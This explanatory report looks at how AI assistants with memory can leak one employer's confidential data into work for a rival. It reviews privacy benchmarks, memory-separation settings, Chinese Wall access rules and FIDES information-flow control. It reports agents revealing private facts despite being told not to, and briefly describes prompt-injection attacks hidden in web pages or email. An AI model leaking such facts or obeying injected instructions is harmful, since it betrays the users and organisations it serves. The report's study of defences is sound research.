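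Rewards for being thorough are another likely cause. Mireshghallah and colleagues suspect that models learn to share everything they have because it makes their answers look more helpful. Fu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they reworded the employees' requests to ask GPT-5 to be thorough and specific, it leaked substantially more. When the requests also listed particular sources and details, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled, and GPT-5 conveyed less of the essential content.

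The second result needs some care, because in the sample instruction that Fu and colleagues print, the manager chose the disclosure by telling the agent to mention Ethan's delayed promotion. The first result is more worrying for Mara, because "be thorough" is a normal instruction for someone preparing a forecast.

*Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence about causes because it reports an experiment with a control group. The experiment tested fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers had a model generate 3,000 exchanges with an office assistant, with two equally effective replies to each request. In one reply, the assistant looked through whatever emails and files it thought relevant without asking, and in the other it asked the user's permission first. The researchers then fine-tuned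 copies of the same models on one set of replies or the other, neither of which contained a privacy violation.

The copies that had learned to go ahead without asking became much less discreet in situations unrelated to office work. They lost an average of 70.2% of their accuracy on PrivacyLens, an older set of 493 scenarios about agents and private information, and 15% on CIMemories. The copies that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the drop.

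Real training data had a weaker effect in the same direction. Two OpenAI models lost 17% to 19% of their PrivacyLens accuracy after fine-tuning on customer-support conversations, and 20% to 24% after fine-tuning on sympathetic conversations about people's feelings. Fine-tuning on school maths problems made almost no difference. After fine-tuning on either kind of conversation, the models' scores on a standard safety test changed by at most 2% and they retained their general knowledge, so a company that ran only the usual checks would have missed the drop in PrivacyLens accuracy.

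Goel and colleagues used older models, the newest being GPT-4.1, and current models may be more robust. Still, many customers want office assistants that act without asking, and a company that fine-tunes a model for this purpose should test again afterwards whether it withholds what it should.

### Training a model to hold back

Training can also make a model more discreet. *It Takes Two*, from May 2026, describes SelfCI, a method in which a model acts as its own teacher. The training examples mark which facts a task needs and which it must leave out. The model first writes reasons for each decision. One copy of the model then gets the reasons for sharing, and another gets the reasons for withholding. The model being trained gets neither set, but at each step the training pushes it towards words that both copies rate as likely.

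The main memory experiment tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that anyone can download, on the CIMemories tasks. Before training, the model had revealed about 26% of the facts at least once after 48 tasks. After SelfCI training, the figure stayed below 5%. An earlier method, which gave the model a single combined score for sharing and withholding, reduced it only to about 21%. On a separate test, the model's score for including what the task needed barely changed after SelfCI training, from 65.8% to 64.1%, so the method didn't work by making the model say less about everything.

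The improvement was much smaller when the model worked as an agent with tools. On PrivacyLens, its leakage rate fell only from 56.6% to 47.1%. That setting is closer to Mara's, since her assistant reads mail and sends messages. The experiments also checked only final answers, so they don't show whether the training would keep Alder's plan out of a web search. The largest model tested was far smaller than those behind commercial assistants.

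Most of the forbidden facts in these tests don't help with the task. For example, a person's bonus is irrelevant to explaining their symptoms. In Mara's case, however, Alder's price plan would improve Birch's forecast. A model that has learned from this kind of training to leave out whatever a task doesn't need might still use the plan, unless the training examples also include facts that are useful but forbidden.

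### What the tests miss

Many tests clear an agent's memory between tasks. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework*, argue that such tests can't detect a class of leaks. In their example, a legal research agent helps a lawyer on Monday with a brief involving a witness whose identity is sealed. On Friday a lawyer from another team asks the agent about precedents, and it mentions the witness's name. A test that cleared the agent's memory before Friday's task wouldn't detect this leak.

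CI-Work carries no memory from one case to the next. CIMemories and PersistBench include memories, but they give the model a finished list, so they don't test what an assistant decides to save from Alder's emails.

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) is one test that does carry information from task to task. The researchers planted private strings of text in one task for a team of agents and looked for them in the output of the next. Depending on the model, 2.6% to 4.9% of the strings reappeared. These rates are lower than the others, but the researchers counted only exact copies, so an agent that turned "a 10% price cut" into "a tenth off" would have passed.

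Most tests share a milder form of this limit, because they look for facts that the agent states. The judge in CIMemories counts a fact as disclosed only if the message gives its entire value. It ignores hints, so it would not count a forecast of 92,000 units as revealing anything about Alder. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) found that secrets in the context window can also leave traces in harmless-looking text, and that a judge reading for meaning overlooks these traces.

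Newer benchmarks, or standard tests, are getting closer to Mara's problem. In August, *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) identified only two that apply contextual integrity to persistent memory, one of them CIMemories. Since then, *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) has added a test of sensitive facts that emerge only when an agent combines records from several sessions, and *HEAMS* (2026) has included contextual integrity in a wider evaluation of memory systems. None of these benchmarks appears to include a user who works for several employers. A benchmark for that situation would need files from rival organisations, each with its own confidentiality terms, and tasks where one organisation's secret would improve the work for another.

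### Running Birch's forecast with and without Alder's plan

Use without disclosure is hard to see in a single answer, but a comparison can reveal it. Ask for Birch's forecast once with Alder's plan in the assistant's memory and once without it. If the plan has no influence, the answers should be the same apart from random variation. *It Takes Two* expresses this ideal as an equation, which for Birch's forecast becomes:

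P(answer | Birch's records, Alder's plan, task) = P(answer | Birch's records, task)

P is the probability that the assistant gives a particular answer, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation requires each possible answer to be as likely with the plan as without it.

*AgentTell* applies a similar comparison to agents that browse the web. In each task, the agent learns a private fact on one site and then makes a choice on another, where one option matches the fact and a general option works just as well. Some sessions leave out the first step to show what the agent would have chosen anyway. Agents that held a private fact picked the matching option in 61.1% of sessions, even though the user had told them not to reveal personal details to any website. The figure was 90.3% in one scenario where the fact was membership of an organisation such as a trade union. In sessions where the agent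 had noted that it must not share the information, it still revealed it 56.7% of the time.

For Mara's assistant, the test could go like this:

1. Open two new accounts and give both of them Birch's records. Clearing an old account isn't enough, because Jarin and colleagues found that all five of the assistants they studied still disclosed some personal details after users had deleted everything.
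2. In one account, first carry out January's margin check for Alder, so that the assistant forms its memory in the usual way. Use an invented price plan, since running the test with the real one would itself put Alder's secret to work on Birch's forecast.
3. Ask both accounts for the spring forecast many times, in the same words and from the same starting memory.
4. Repeat the test with a plan to *raise* Alder's prices by 10%.

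The last step matters because any extra text in memory can change an answer a little. If the assistant is using the plan, a price cut should lower Birch's forecast towards 92,000, and a price rise should increase it towards 108,000.

The number of runs needed depends on how much the forecasts vary from run to run. If their standard deviation is 3,000 units, then with 20 runs in each account the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 950, so a gap of 8,000 would be unmistakable. A price cut of 1% would shift the forecast by only 800. Detecting that shift with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 220 runs in each account.

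Besides the number, the comparison should include the cover notes, the files the assistant opens, the searches it runs and its refusals, since these might all differ between the accounts.

An assistant could also pass the test by being useless, for instance by giving the same vague forecast whatever it knows, so the test must also check that the forecast makes good use of Birch's own records. *It Takes Two* found evidence of this risk when it trained a model directly on a version of the equation above. The model withheld more of what it should, but it also left out much more of what its tasks needed.

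Even a well-run test can't detect what Mara herself adds from memory, because the same hint from her would lower both forecasts by about the same amount.

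## Does a separate agent or memory for each employer solve the problem?

If Mara's assistant can't see Alder's price plan while it works for Birch, it can't state the plan, use it or hint at it. Whether separation achieves this depends on how complete it is. From weakest to strongest, Mara could choose:

1. **One memory with an instruction to be discreet.** The assistant can see everything, and Mara tells it not to share one client's information with another.
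2. **One memory sorted by employer.** The assistant still sees everything, but under separate headings for Alder, Birch and Cedar.
3. **Separate memories under one account.** Each client has its own project, and a setting keeps one project's notes and chats out of the others.
4. **Separate agents that exchange messages.** Each client's agent holds only that client's files but can ask the other agents for help.
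5. **Fully separate accounts.** Each account connects to one client's mailbox and files, and nothing passes between them.

| Arrangement | Effect on the five routes from Alder to Birch | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| One memory, told to be discreet | Makes direct statements and revealing searches rarer, but doesn't stop recall or use without disclosure, and may prompt refusals that hint at the secret | The assistant sees everything |
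| One memory, sorted | Makes all five somewhat less likely and blocks none | The assistant sees everything |
| Separate memories, one account | Blocks recall, and blocks the other four if memory is the plan's only way in | Connected mailboxes and files |
| Separate agents with messages | Blocks all five unless an agent passes the plan on | The messages |
| Separate accounts | Blocks all five | Mara herself |

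No arrangement stops the assistant from leaking Alder's secret while it works for Alder. Even in a sealed account, it could type the planned 10% cut into a web search.

### Sorting one memory

Telling an assistant to withhold sensitive information is weak protection on its own. Even with that instruction, GPT-5 leaked some in about a fifth of the office tasks in CI-Work.

*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* tests whether sorting memories by topic helps. It uses the PersistBench questions, where memories from one part of a user's life can intrude on an answer about another. Seven models received the same memories, either as a plain list or under headings such as health, finance and schedule.

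With the plain list, irrelevant memories affected 56.2% of answers on average. The best sorting method, which let a model add headings when the standard ones didn't fit, lowered that rate by 8.8 percentage points, but nearly half the answers were still affected. DeepSeek V3.2's rate fell from 69.0% to 55.0%. The models also became slightly better at using relevant memories, so sorting has little downside.

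Mara would probably benefit less, because one of the eleven standard headings, "employment", could hold the work of all three clients. Giving each client a heading might not be enough. Sorting worked best when memories fell into clearly separate areas, and it could fail when a memory under one heading was related in meaning to one under another, as Alder's prices are to Birch's sales.

The researchers also tried showing the models only memories close enough in meaning to the question. This cut leakage to 24.4%, but the models failed to make good use of a helpful memory in 71.3% of cases, up from 23.3%. For Mara, this filter could let through a note about packaging prices because it closely matches a request for a packaging forecast, and leave out a note that she likes short tables because it doesn't.

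### Checking each memory before the assistant sees it

*HEAMS*, from November 2026, compares five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6 Luna. In each of 729 tasks, the agent wrote a message using a memory that contained both facts it could share and facts it shouldn't. It leaked something in 57.6% to 71.7% of tasks, depending on the memory system. With no memory, it leaked something in 2.9% of tasks, but only a third of its messages were helpful.

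The researchers added a checking step to their own system, MilaMem. A language model reads each memory that a search returns, and passes sensitive information to the agent only if the task clearly needs it. The share of tasks with a leak fell from 57.6% to 31.8%, but the share of helpful messages also fell, from 74.9% to 70.1%.

Unlike an instruction to be discreet, this kind of check keeps a withheld memory from ever reaching the agent, so the memory can't influence a number in its answer either. But in Mara's case, a checker that tests whether the task needs a fact might let Alder's price cut through, because it makes Birch's forecast more accurate. It would be better to check which client the fact came from. HEAMS didn't test such a rule, and it covers only one user's personal memory.

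Removing a fact later is also hard. When users asked the agent to forget something, MilaMem succeeded 47% of the time, Letta 19% and the other three systems never. Requests to correct a fact succeeded at most 3.7% of the time. This is partly because some of the systems, as the researchers had connected them, offered no way to delete a memory on request. Still, Mara shouldn't rely on typing "forget Alder's price cut" into a chat.

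Keeping a fact out of memory worked better. With a rule against storing a certain kind of information, MilaMem recalled at most 15.6% of the prohibited facts, compared with up to 100% without the rule. It also lost about 15% of the facts it was allowed to keep.

### What ChatGPT and Claude offer

ChatGPT and Claude both let users give each project its own memory, but the default settings for personal accounts don't fully separate projects.

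In ChatGPT, a project has either default memory or project-only memory. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* explains that on personal and Business plans, a chat in a default project can draw on chats elsewhere in the account, including those in other default projects. If Mara creates projects for Alder and Birch and keeps the default setting, ChatGPT can draw on Alder's chats when she works on Birch's forecast. On Enterprise and Edu plans, a project's chats stay within that project, but a default project can still use the account's saved memories.

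Project-only memory closes both gaps. Chats in the project can't use saved memories or conversations from outside it, and outside chats can't refer to the project. OpenAI recommends this setting for managing clients. Mara has to choose it separately for each project, and a change may take a few hours to apply. She also can't see a list of a project's memories.

The project-only setting applies to memory, so ChatGPT could still find the plan in Mara's email. Connected apps work inside projects, and ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm before an app searches outside the project. If Mara has connected all her mailboxes and is in a hurry, she may approve a search for "packaging prices March" that returns Alder's January email. Project-only memory is therefore much more useful if she connects only Birch's mailbox when she works for Birch, but a mailbox is connected to her account rather than to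 a single project.

She would also lose ChatGPT Work, the agent that carries out longer tasks in ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't offer it in project-only projects. Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* reports that, outside those projects, the agent receives a profile of the user at the start of each task. An agent can also open the working folders of other tasks, but only if the user tells it to. A request to "reuse the margin spreadsheet from last month" might bring Alder's file into a task for Birch.

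Claude's projects don't read each other's memories, but information can still pass between them through ordinary chats. Ordinary chats can use a project's memory by default, and Anthropic says that projects also use the memory from ordinary chats. Suppose Mara asks Claude in an ordinary chat to plan her week. Claude might recall Alder's March price change from the Alder project and save a note about it to her account memory, which the Birch project can read.

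To close that path, she has to turn off "Use account memory" for each project. Anthropic's *Bringing memory to Claude* (2025) says each project has a separate memory, so someone who set up projects then may not realise that full separation now requires this step. For a single sensitive task, it may be simpler to turn off memory for that chat before sending the first message, which she can do inside or outside a project.

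Mara can't easily confirm that any of this worked. ChatGPT may list the sources it used to personalise a response, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. She would get better evidence from the comparison described earlier, with an invented price plan in one account and none in the other.

### What happens when separate agents talk

Giving each client its own agent separates their information further, since Birch's agent has no access to Alder's mailbox. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026), which presents 265 scenarios in which colleagues share an AI system. In each, a team member must make a decision that depends on facts other members hold. For example, a discharge coordinator needs to know from a doctor whether a patient is stable, from a physiotherapist whether the patient can walk unaided, and from a social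 worker whether there is help at home.

Every fact has labels for whether the decision needs it and which colleagues may know it. Every decision is possible without a privacy violation. The system should gather the needed facts and leave out the rest, such as a colleague's reason for being absent.

Gupta and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, a single agent sees everything. In the other two, each person has an agent that sees only that person's information, and the agents communicate either through a coordinator or directly. All eight models had a strict instruction to put privacy first.

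| | One agent sees everything | Agents under a coordinator | Agents talking directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate facts surfaced, average of eight models | 36.8% | 26.4% | 19.0% |
| – GPT-6 Astra | 19.3% | 15.6% | 11.9% |
| – Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.3% | 18.1% | 11.4% |
| Needed facts gathered, average | 96% | 70% | 57% |
| Correct decisions, average | 72% | 49% | 53% |

Separation roughly halved the leakage, but the agents also found much less of what they needed. Gupta and colleagues think much of the privacy gain came from sharing less information overall. Moving from one agent to several talking directly lowered the share of correct decisions from 83% to 71% with Claude Fable 5.1 and from 76% to 42% with GPT-6 Astra.

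These figures include more than leaks to outsiders. A fact counts as surfaced if it appears in a message between agents or in the summary that an agent writes before deciding, even if the final answer omits it. Surfacing in one of three runs is enough. People who checked a sample of 599 labels disagreed with 81 of them, and in 80 of those cases PiSAs prohibits a fact that they considered appropriate.

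The paper also reports that the single agent failed in 100% of runs, but the scoring guarantees that result. A run fails if the system surfaces one inappropriate fact, misses one needed fact or exposes one fact to a colleague who shouldn't know it. Because everyone uses the same agent, the scoring counts every fact that someone shouldn't know as exposed before the agent has done anything, so even a perfectly discreet agent would fail every run. The failure rates for separate agents, from 79.6% to 100%, do reflect their behaviour, though one missed fact is enough to fail a run.

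Adding a shared memory moved most violations into that memory and made them more common. When agents using GPT-5.6 Sol talked directly, 13.4% of the facts that should have stayed hidden from someone reached the wrong person's agent. Gupta and colleagues then gave each agent a private memory and added a shared one. The agents sent about 3 messages per task instead of 13, and the hidden facts no longer appeared in the text they were working with. But 33.9% of those facts were in a memory that the wrong agent could read, nearly always the shared one. With private memories alone, the total stayed at 13.4%. If Mara uses separate agents, a common notebook for "things all my agents should know" would undo much of the benefit.

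PiSAs has many users in one organisation, so its scores for exposing facts to the wrong colleague don't carry over directly to Mara. Her agents would work for several organisations but report only to her, and she is allowed to know everything they hold. The scores for including inappropriate facts are more relevant, because her agents also have to leave out information they can see. PiSAs scores each task separately, so it can't show whether something learned for Alder in January would surface in Birch's work in February.

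### Why rivals are the hard case

The most useful result in PiSAs for Mara is that models rarely leaked personal details unrelated to the decision, but often leaked tempting facts, which seem to bear on the decision but shouldn't affect it. Working as a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked 0.2% of the unrelated details and 42.9% of the tempting facts. It leaked private details attached to a needed fact, such as the medical reason for an absence, 35.7% of the time. The gap was similar across all models and designs, at 1.6% for unrelated details and 53.0% for tempting facts.

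Models are therefore good at leaving out obviously irrelevant information. A current model would probably omit a Cedar patient's diagnosis from a packaging forecast without any special arrangement. Alder's price cut, however, looks like a fact that a good forecast should include.

An agent also has more reason to use Alder's plan than the facts in PiSAs. Those facts can mislead an agent but aren't needed for the right decision, whereas Alder's plan would make Birch's forecast more accurate, so even an agent that correctly judges what is relevant would have reason to use it. For two unrelated clients, a single memory and a capable model may be adequate for ordinary work, though a rare leak of patient records would still be serious. Clients that are rivals need an arrangement that doesn't depend on the model's judgment of what is relevant.

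Separate agents help, but they don't remove the temptation. When the agents talked directly to each other, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate for tempting facts fell to 17.8%. Suppose Birch's agent asks the others whether they know of anything that could affect packaging demand this spring. To answer honestly and helpfully, Alder's agent would have to mention the price cut.

### Filtering what comes out

Another option is to leave the assistant unchanged and check what it writes. Gupta and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker, a filter based on the theory of contextual integrity. It breaks a draft into separate flows of information, identifies the theory's five parameters for each, and assesses whether the flow is appropriate. It then removes or generalises any information that fails this check.

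The paper reports that, with GPT-5.6 Sol as a single agent, the filter reduced the share of inappropriate facts from 24.8% to 6.2%, but also reduced the share of needed facts from 97.0% to 77.9%. A second filter, Privasis, uses a small model trained to remove sensitive details to rewrite the text. It protected privacy about as well and kept slightly less of the needed information.

The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the filters ran on a sample of the scenarios, while the unfiltered figures come from the main experiment. On a sample of 36 scenarios elsewhere in the paper, the same model with the same strict instruction but no filter surfaced only 6.5% of inappropriate facts and gathered 81.4% of the needed ones. If the filters ran on a similar sample, they improved very little on the instruction alone.

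A filter could catch a cover note that mentions Alder's price cut. It could also check web searches if Mara's software sent them through it. It would have more trouble with the forecast itself, which never mentions Alder.

### Three sealed assistants and one calendar

Fully separate accounts avoid most of these problems. They resemble a law firm's rule that an agent may open only one client matter at a time, except that Mara doesn't need software to enforce the separation.

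With a separate assistant for each employer, she would pay for three subscriptions and teach each assistant her preferences separately. No assistant could warn her that a new request from Birch conflicts with her work for Alder. She would also still remember Alder's plan while working for Birch.

The most immediate problem is her calendar. Suppose each client needs four one-hour meetings a week, and each assistant picks hours at random from a 40-hour week without seeing what the others have booked. The chance that Birch's meetings all avoid Alder's is:

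(36 × 35 × 34 × 33) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 64%

The chance that Cedar's four then avoid all eight is about 39%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 25% chance of no clash, so Mara would be double-booked in about three weeks out of four.

A shared busy/free view fixes this. It marks each hour of the week busy or free, with no titles, places or client names. An assistant checks the view before accepting a meeting and marks the hour busy as soon as it books the meeting. If two assistants try to take the same hour, the calendar software accepts the first request and rejects the second.

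PiSAs offers some support for sharing so little. In one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol assigned work to colleagues whose constraints included private details, such as an oncology appointment from 10 to 11. Marking these details as sensitive reduced leakage only from 18.0% to 16.5%, while supplying a plain version, such as "unavailable from 10 to 11", reduced it to 4.9%. A busy/free view goes further because it contains only the plain version.

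The view is also more reliable than having agents arrange meetings by message. In the PiSAs scheduling tasks with a coordinator, Claude Fable 5.1 found the right schedule in every run. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it gathered only 11% of the facts it needed.

But Mara's busy hours can also reveal a deal, just as they helped Birch guess at Alder's price change. Suppose that later in the year Alder secretly negotiates to buy a smaller packaging maker and needs Mara's help. Her booked time rises from 12 hours a week to 35, including late evenings and Sundays. If Birch provides the account in which its assistant runs, its staff may be able to see the view of her busy hours, and they know that only four of those hours are for Birch. If they have also heard that the smaller firm is for sale, they may guess that Alder is trying to buy it, and Birch may make its own offer.

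The earlier suggestion to offer only a few free slots needs a limit on repeated requests. If the calendar software offered three new hours each time an assistant asked, 14 requests could reveal every free hour in a 40-hour week. The software could instead keep offering the same three hours until Mara books one or rejects them herself, though some meetings would then happen later than necessary.

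## Can fixed rules guarantee that one employer's data never reaches another?

If every file carries a correct label and ordinary software checks each of the assistant's actions in advance, fixed rules can guarantee that the assistant never sends Birch a document built from Alder's files, whatever the language model outputs. The guarantee doesn't cover what Mara remembers, and the rules also block some harmless work. Most of the theory is decades older than AI agents and began with the ethical walls of financial firms.

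### The Brewer-Nash model

*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) turned those walls into rules that a computer can enforce. In its model, each file concerns one company, and all the files about that company form its company dataset. The datasets of competing companies form a conflict class. Alder and Birch would be in a packaging class, and Cedar in a hospital class.

The computer records which files each person has opened. Under the read rule, a person may open a file only if they have already opened another of that company's files or have opened nothing in its conflict class. A new adviser can open any company's files first. After opening an Alder file, the adviser can still open Cedar's files but not Birch's.

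Under this rule, Mara would have to give up one of her clients. Brewer and Nash prove that a firm needs at least as many advisers as there are companies in its largest conflict class, so Alder and Birch need two advisers.

The read rule isn't enough, even when people obey it. Suppose Mara works only for Alder and Cedar, while Tom, another freelancer, works for Birch and Cedar. Mara's assistant makes a cost spreadsheet for Cedar by copying Alder's, and saves it in Cedar's shared folder with Alder's cost per tonne of cardboard still in a hidden column. A month later, Tom's assistant looks in that folder for a template and opens the file. Alder's costs have reached an adviser to Birch, although neither freelancer broke the read rule.

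Brewer and Nash block this path with a write rule. A person may write to a company's files only if the read rule allows access and the person has not read any other company's confidential files. The table shows what happens to Mara under both rules.

| Mara's requests, in order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read Alder's price plan | Allowed | It is the first file she opens |
| Save a margin check in Alder's files | Allowed | She has read only Alder's files |
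| Read Cedar's budget | Allowed | Cedar is in a different conflict class |
| Correct Cedar's budget | Refused | She has read Alder's files |
| Save a second margin check for Alder | Refused | She has now read Cedar's files |
| Read Birch's order book | Refused | Birch is in the same class as Alder |

Once Mara reads Cedar's budget, she can no longer write to Alder's files. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, points out that anyone who has read two companies' files can't write to either, so a consultant who could work normally for one client can only read files after taking on a second.

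The Brewer-Nash rules do keep each company's confidential information within its own dataset. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024) restated the rules more precisely and used software to check the proofs, including the proof of this property. But they mention a Unix version of the model that replaces the original write rule with a different mechanism.

*On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) loosens the write rule by adding new walls as data moves. Mara might then be able to write to Cedar's files after reading Alder's, but doing so would close Cedar's files to anyone who had read Birch's. Tom would lose access to his own client's folder because Mara had written to it.

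The original model also has an exception that lets everyone read sanitised information, meaning data disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. Brewer and Nash assume that this is possible, but warn that it takes enough data to stop readers from working out a company's original data. Data from two packaging makers isn't enough. Suppose Mara reports that her packaging clients pay an average of £950 for a tonne of cardboard. If Birch pays £1,000 and knows that she has only one other packaging client, it can calculate that the other pays 2 × 950 − 1,000 = £900.

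### Conflicts don't fall into neat groups

Putting each company in exactly one conflict class works only if conflict is transitive, meaning that if A conflicts with B and B conflicts with C, then A also conflicts with C. The computer scientist T. Y. Lin objected in 1989 that real conflicts often aren't transitive. *Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Gupta, 2009), a student project that Lin supervised, illustrates the objection with the Cold War, in which the United States and the United Kingdom were each in conflict with the Soviet Union but were allies.

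Suppose Mara's fourth client is Dale, which makes plastic film and competes with Birch but not with Alder. If all three are in one class, nobody may advise both Alder and Dale, even though they don't compete. If the software uses two classes, Birch has to be in both, which the model doesn't allow.

According to Capozucca and colleagues, specialists now generally accept Lin's point. The remedy is to replace the classes with a list of conflicting pairs, here Alder–Birch and Birch–Dale. The read rule works just as well with this list, and the write rule never depended on the classes, because it confines each company's information whether or not the companies compete. Gupta's conclusion that Brewer and Nash's theory "collapses" is therefore too strong.

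### Separating the user from the session

Sandhu traced the write rule's problems to confusing people with the programs they run. A company has to trust its consultant, since a dishonest one can reveal a secret by telephone. It has less reason to trust every program the consultant uses, because a program can copy data without the consultant knowing. Sandhu therefore applied the write rule to programs and not to people.

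In his version, a person logs in to a session with a fixed label, and every program in it carries that label. A session labelled "Alder" can read and write Alder's files. A session labelled "Alder and Cedar" can read both companies' files but can write only to files labelled with both names. Mara could save the margin check in an Alder session, close that session, and correct Cedar's budget in a Cedar session. *FreeBSD Mandatory Access Control Usage for Implementing Enterprise Security Policies* (Bolshakov and Reshetova, 2007) describes how to set up such sessions on FreeBSD, a free operating system.

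Even this version wouldn't let Mara advise both Alder and Birch. Sandhu's computer also keeps a label for each human user, covering everything they have read in any session, and blocks them from reading the files of a second, competing company. Brewer and Nash had already warned against judging each combination of user and program separately, because a person could then read two rivals' files by using two programs.

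To fit Mara's case, the software has to drop the read rule for her and keep it for her assistant. That goes beyond what Sandhu proposed, but it seems reasonable here because both firms hired Mara knowing she had other clients, and her contracts already govern how she may use what she knows. She may know both firms' plans, but each session of her assistant carries only one firm's label, so in a Birch session the assistant can't open Alder's mailbox, Alder's files or any note it saved in an Alder session.

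This gives Mara much the same protection as separate accounts for each client, without relying on her to keep them apart. It is just as inconvenient, though, because the write rule covers public places as well as other clients' files. An Alder session may read a public web page but may not write anything that outsiders can see. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent the assistant from searching the web for cardboard prices while working for Alder, or marking Mara as busy in the calendar that all her clients share.

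### What it would take for Birch's forecast to be independent of Alder's plan

The rules so far restrict which files a program can read and write. Noninterference, defined by the computer scientists Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, is the result such rules should achieve. In *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, Rushby (1992) explains that one party doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first does can influence what the second later sees. If this held for Mara's assistant, deleting everything it ever did for Alder from its history would change nothing that Birch sees.

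For a forecast F that an assistant makes from Birch's records b and Alder's confidential information a, the condition is:

F(b, a₁) = F(b, a₂) for every b, a₁ and a₂

Here a₁ and a₂ are any two versions of Alder's secrets. Birch's forecast must be 100,000 units whatever Alder plans, so a forecast of 92,000 that appears only when Alder plans a price cut breaks the condition. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the condition for an assistant must compare the probability of each possible answer, as the equation from *It Takes Two* does.

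The formula compares two runs because, as *Noninterference* explains, a single run can't establish whether a program keeps its secrets. The definition also covers leaks in which the program never copies the secret. *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives the example of a program that sets a public number to 0 if a secret number is even and to 1 if it is odd. Anyone who sees the public number learns whether the secret is even or odd. Similarly, Mara's assistant might choose a cautious standard cover note for Birch over an ordinary one because Alder is about to cut its prices. Neither note contains any text from Alder, but the choice depends on Alder's plan.

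A session that has never received Alder's information satisfies the condition automatically, as long as it shares nothing else with the Alder sessions. It is much harder to show that an assistant has ignored a plan it can see. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that language models mix all their inputs, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to separate the contributions of different sources inside a model. It therefore recommends treating the model as untrusted and enforcing the rules in the software around it.

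### How labels work in an AI agent

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and passes them on to whatever the agent produces. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. In FIDES, the language model can only propose a tool call, such as sending an email. Ordinary code then checks the labels and either makes the call or blocks it.

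A confidentiality label in FIDES can be a set of permitted readers. Only people who may read both of two documents may read something made from them, so the software combines labels by intersection, keeping only the names that appear in both. Alder's price plan has the label {Mara, Alder} and Birch's order book has {Mara, Birch}. For a forecast that draws on both:

{Mara, Alder} ∩ {Mara, Birch} = {Mara}

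The software can't determine which parts of the context window influenced an answer, so by default it treats the answer as influenced by all of them. Before the assistant sends anything, the code checks that every recipient is in the combined label.

| What the context window contains | Label | Send to Alder | Send to Birch | Search the web | Show to Mara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's price plan | {Mara, Alder} | Yes | No | No | Yes |
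| Birch's order book | {Mara, Birch} | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | {Mara} | No | No | No | Yes |
| Published news only | Everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row stops both the 92,000 forecast and a cover note that names Alder. A filter that scans the text for secrets would probably miss the forecast, but this check doesn't depend on the text. It would therefore also block a thank-you note to Birch that the assistant wrote while Alder's plan was in the window.

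FIDES reduces this problem by hiding data from the main model. When a tool returns something with a stricter label than the current context has, the software can store it under a name and show the model only the name. Suppose Mara asks for Alder's margin check and Birch's forecast in a single request:

1. The software stores Alder's plan as A, with the label {Mara, Alder}, and Birch's order book as B, with the label {Mara, Birch}. The main model sees only the two names.
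2. The main model asks a second, isolated model to check the margins using A. The isolated model has no tools, and its answer gets the label {Mara, Alder}.
3. The main model asks the isolated model for a forecast using B. This answer gets the label {Mara, Birch}.
4. The software sends each document to its own client, because the labels allow it.

If the main model mistakenly supplies both A and B for the forecast, the result gets the label {Mara} and the software won't send it to Birch.

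Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what a file says. The model can open the file, in which case its context takes on the file's label, or it can send the isolated model a question with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. FIDES allows a more lenient rule for these short answers. That is sensible against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to hijack the agent, because the word "yes" can't carry an instruction. It is less suitable for trade secrets, because answering "yes" when the question is whether Alder will cut its prices in March gives away most of the secret.

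FIDES also doesn't achieve full noninterference. It blocks data that flows directly into a message, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If both of Mara's standard cover notes are stored as Birch's documents, the assistant could read Alder's plan and then send the cautious one. The note would be correctly labeled, but the decision to send it would leak information about the plan. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker guarantee deliberately, because preventing such leaks would mean that once the agent had read a secret, it could take almost no action that outsiders can observe.

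### Test results

FIDES also labels data as trusted or untrusted. A rule based on these labels stops the agent from taking important actions, such as paying a bill, under the influence of untrusted content. Most of the tests measure resistance to prompt injection, so they concern this rule.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging app Slack. Against an ordinary agent based on GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded, but none succeeded against FIDES when its rules were on.

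The rules also prevented legitimate work. Without any attack, an ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of the tasks across the four settings. That fell to 42% when the agent had to obey the rules, while FIDES completed 50% by hiding data from the main model. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

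*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues that earlier agents broke rules unnecessarily because the model didn't know what they were. The paper's agent, PRUDENTIA, can see the labels and the rule for each tool, and it has to justify opening hidden data. It can also ask the user to vouch for a document once. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, for example, the user can approve the email instead of each job.

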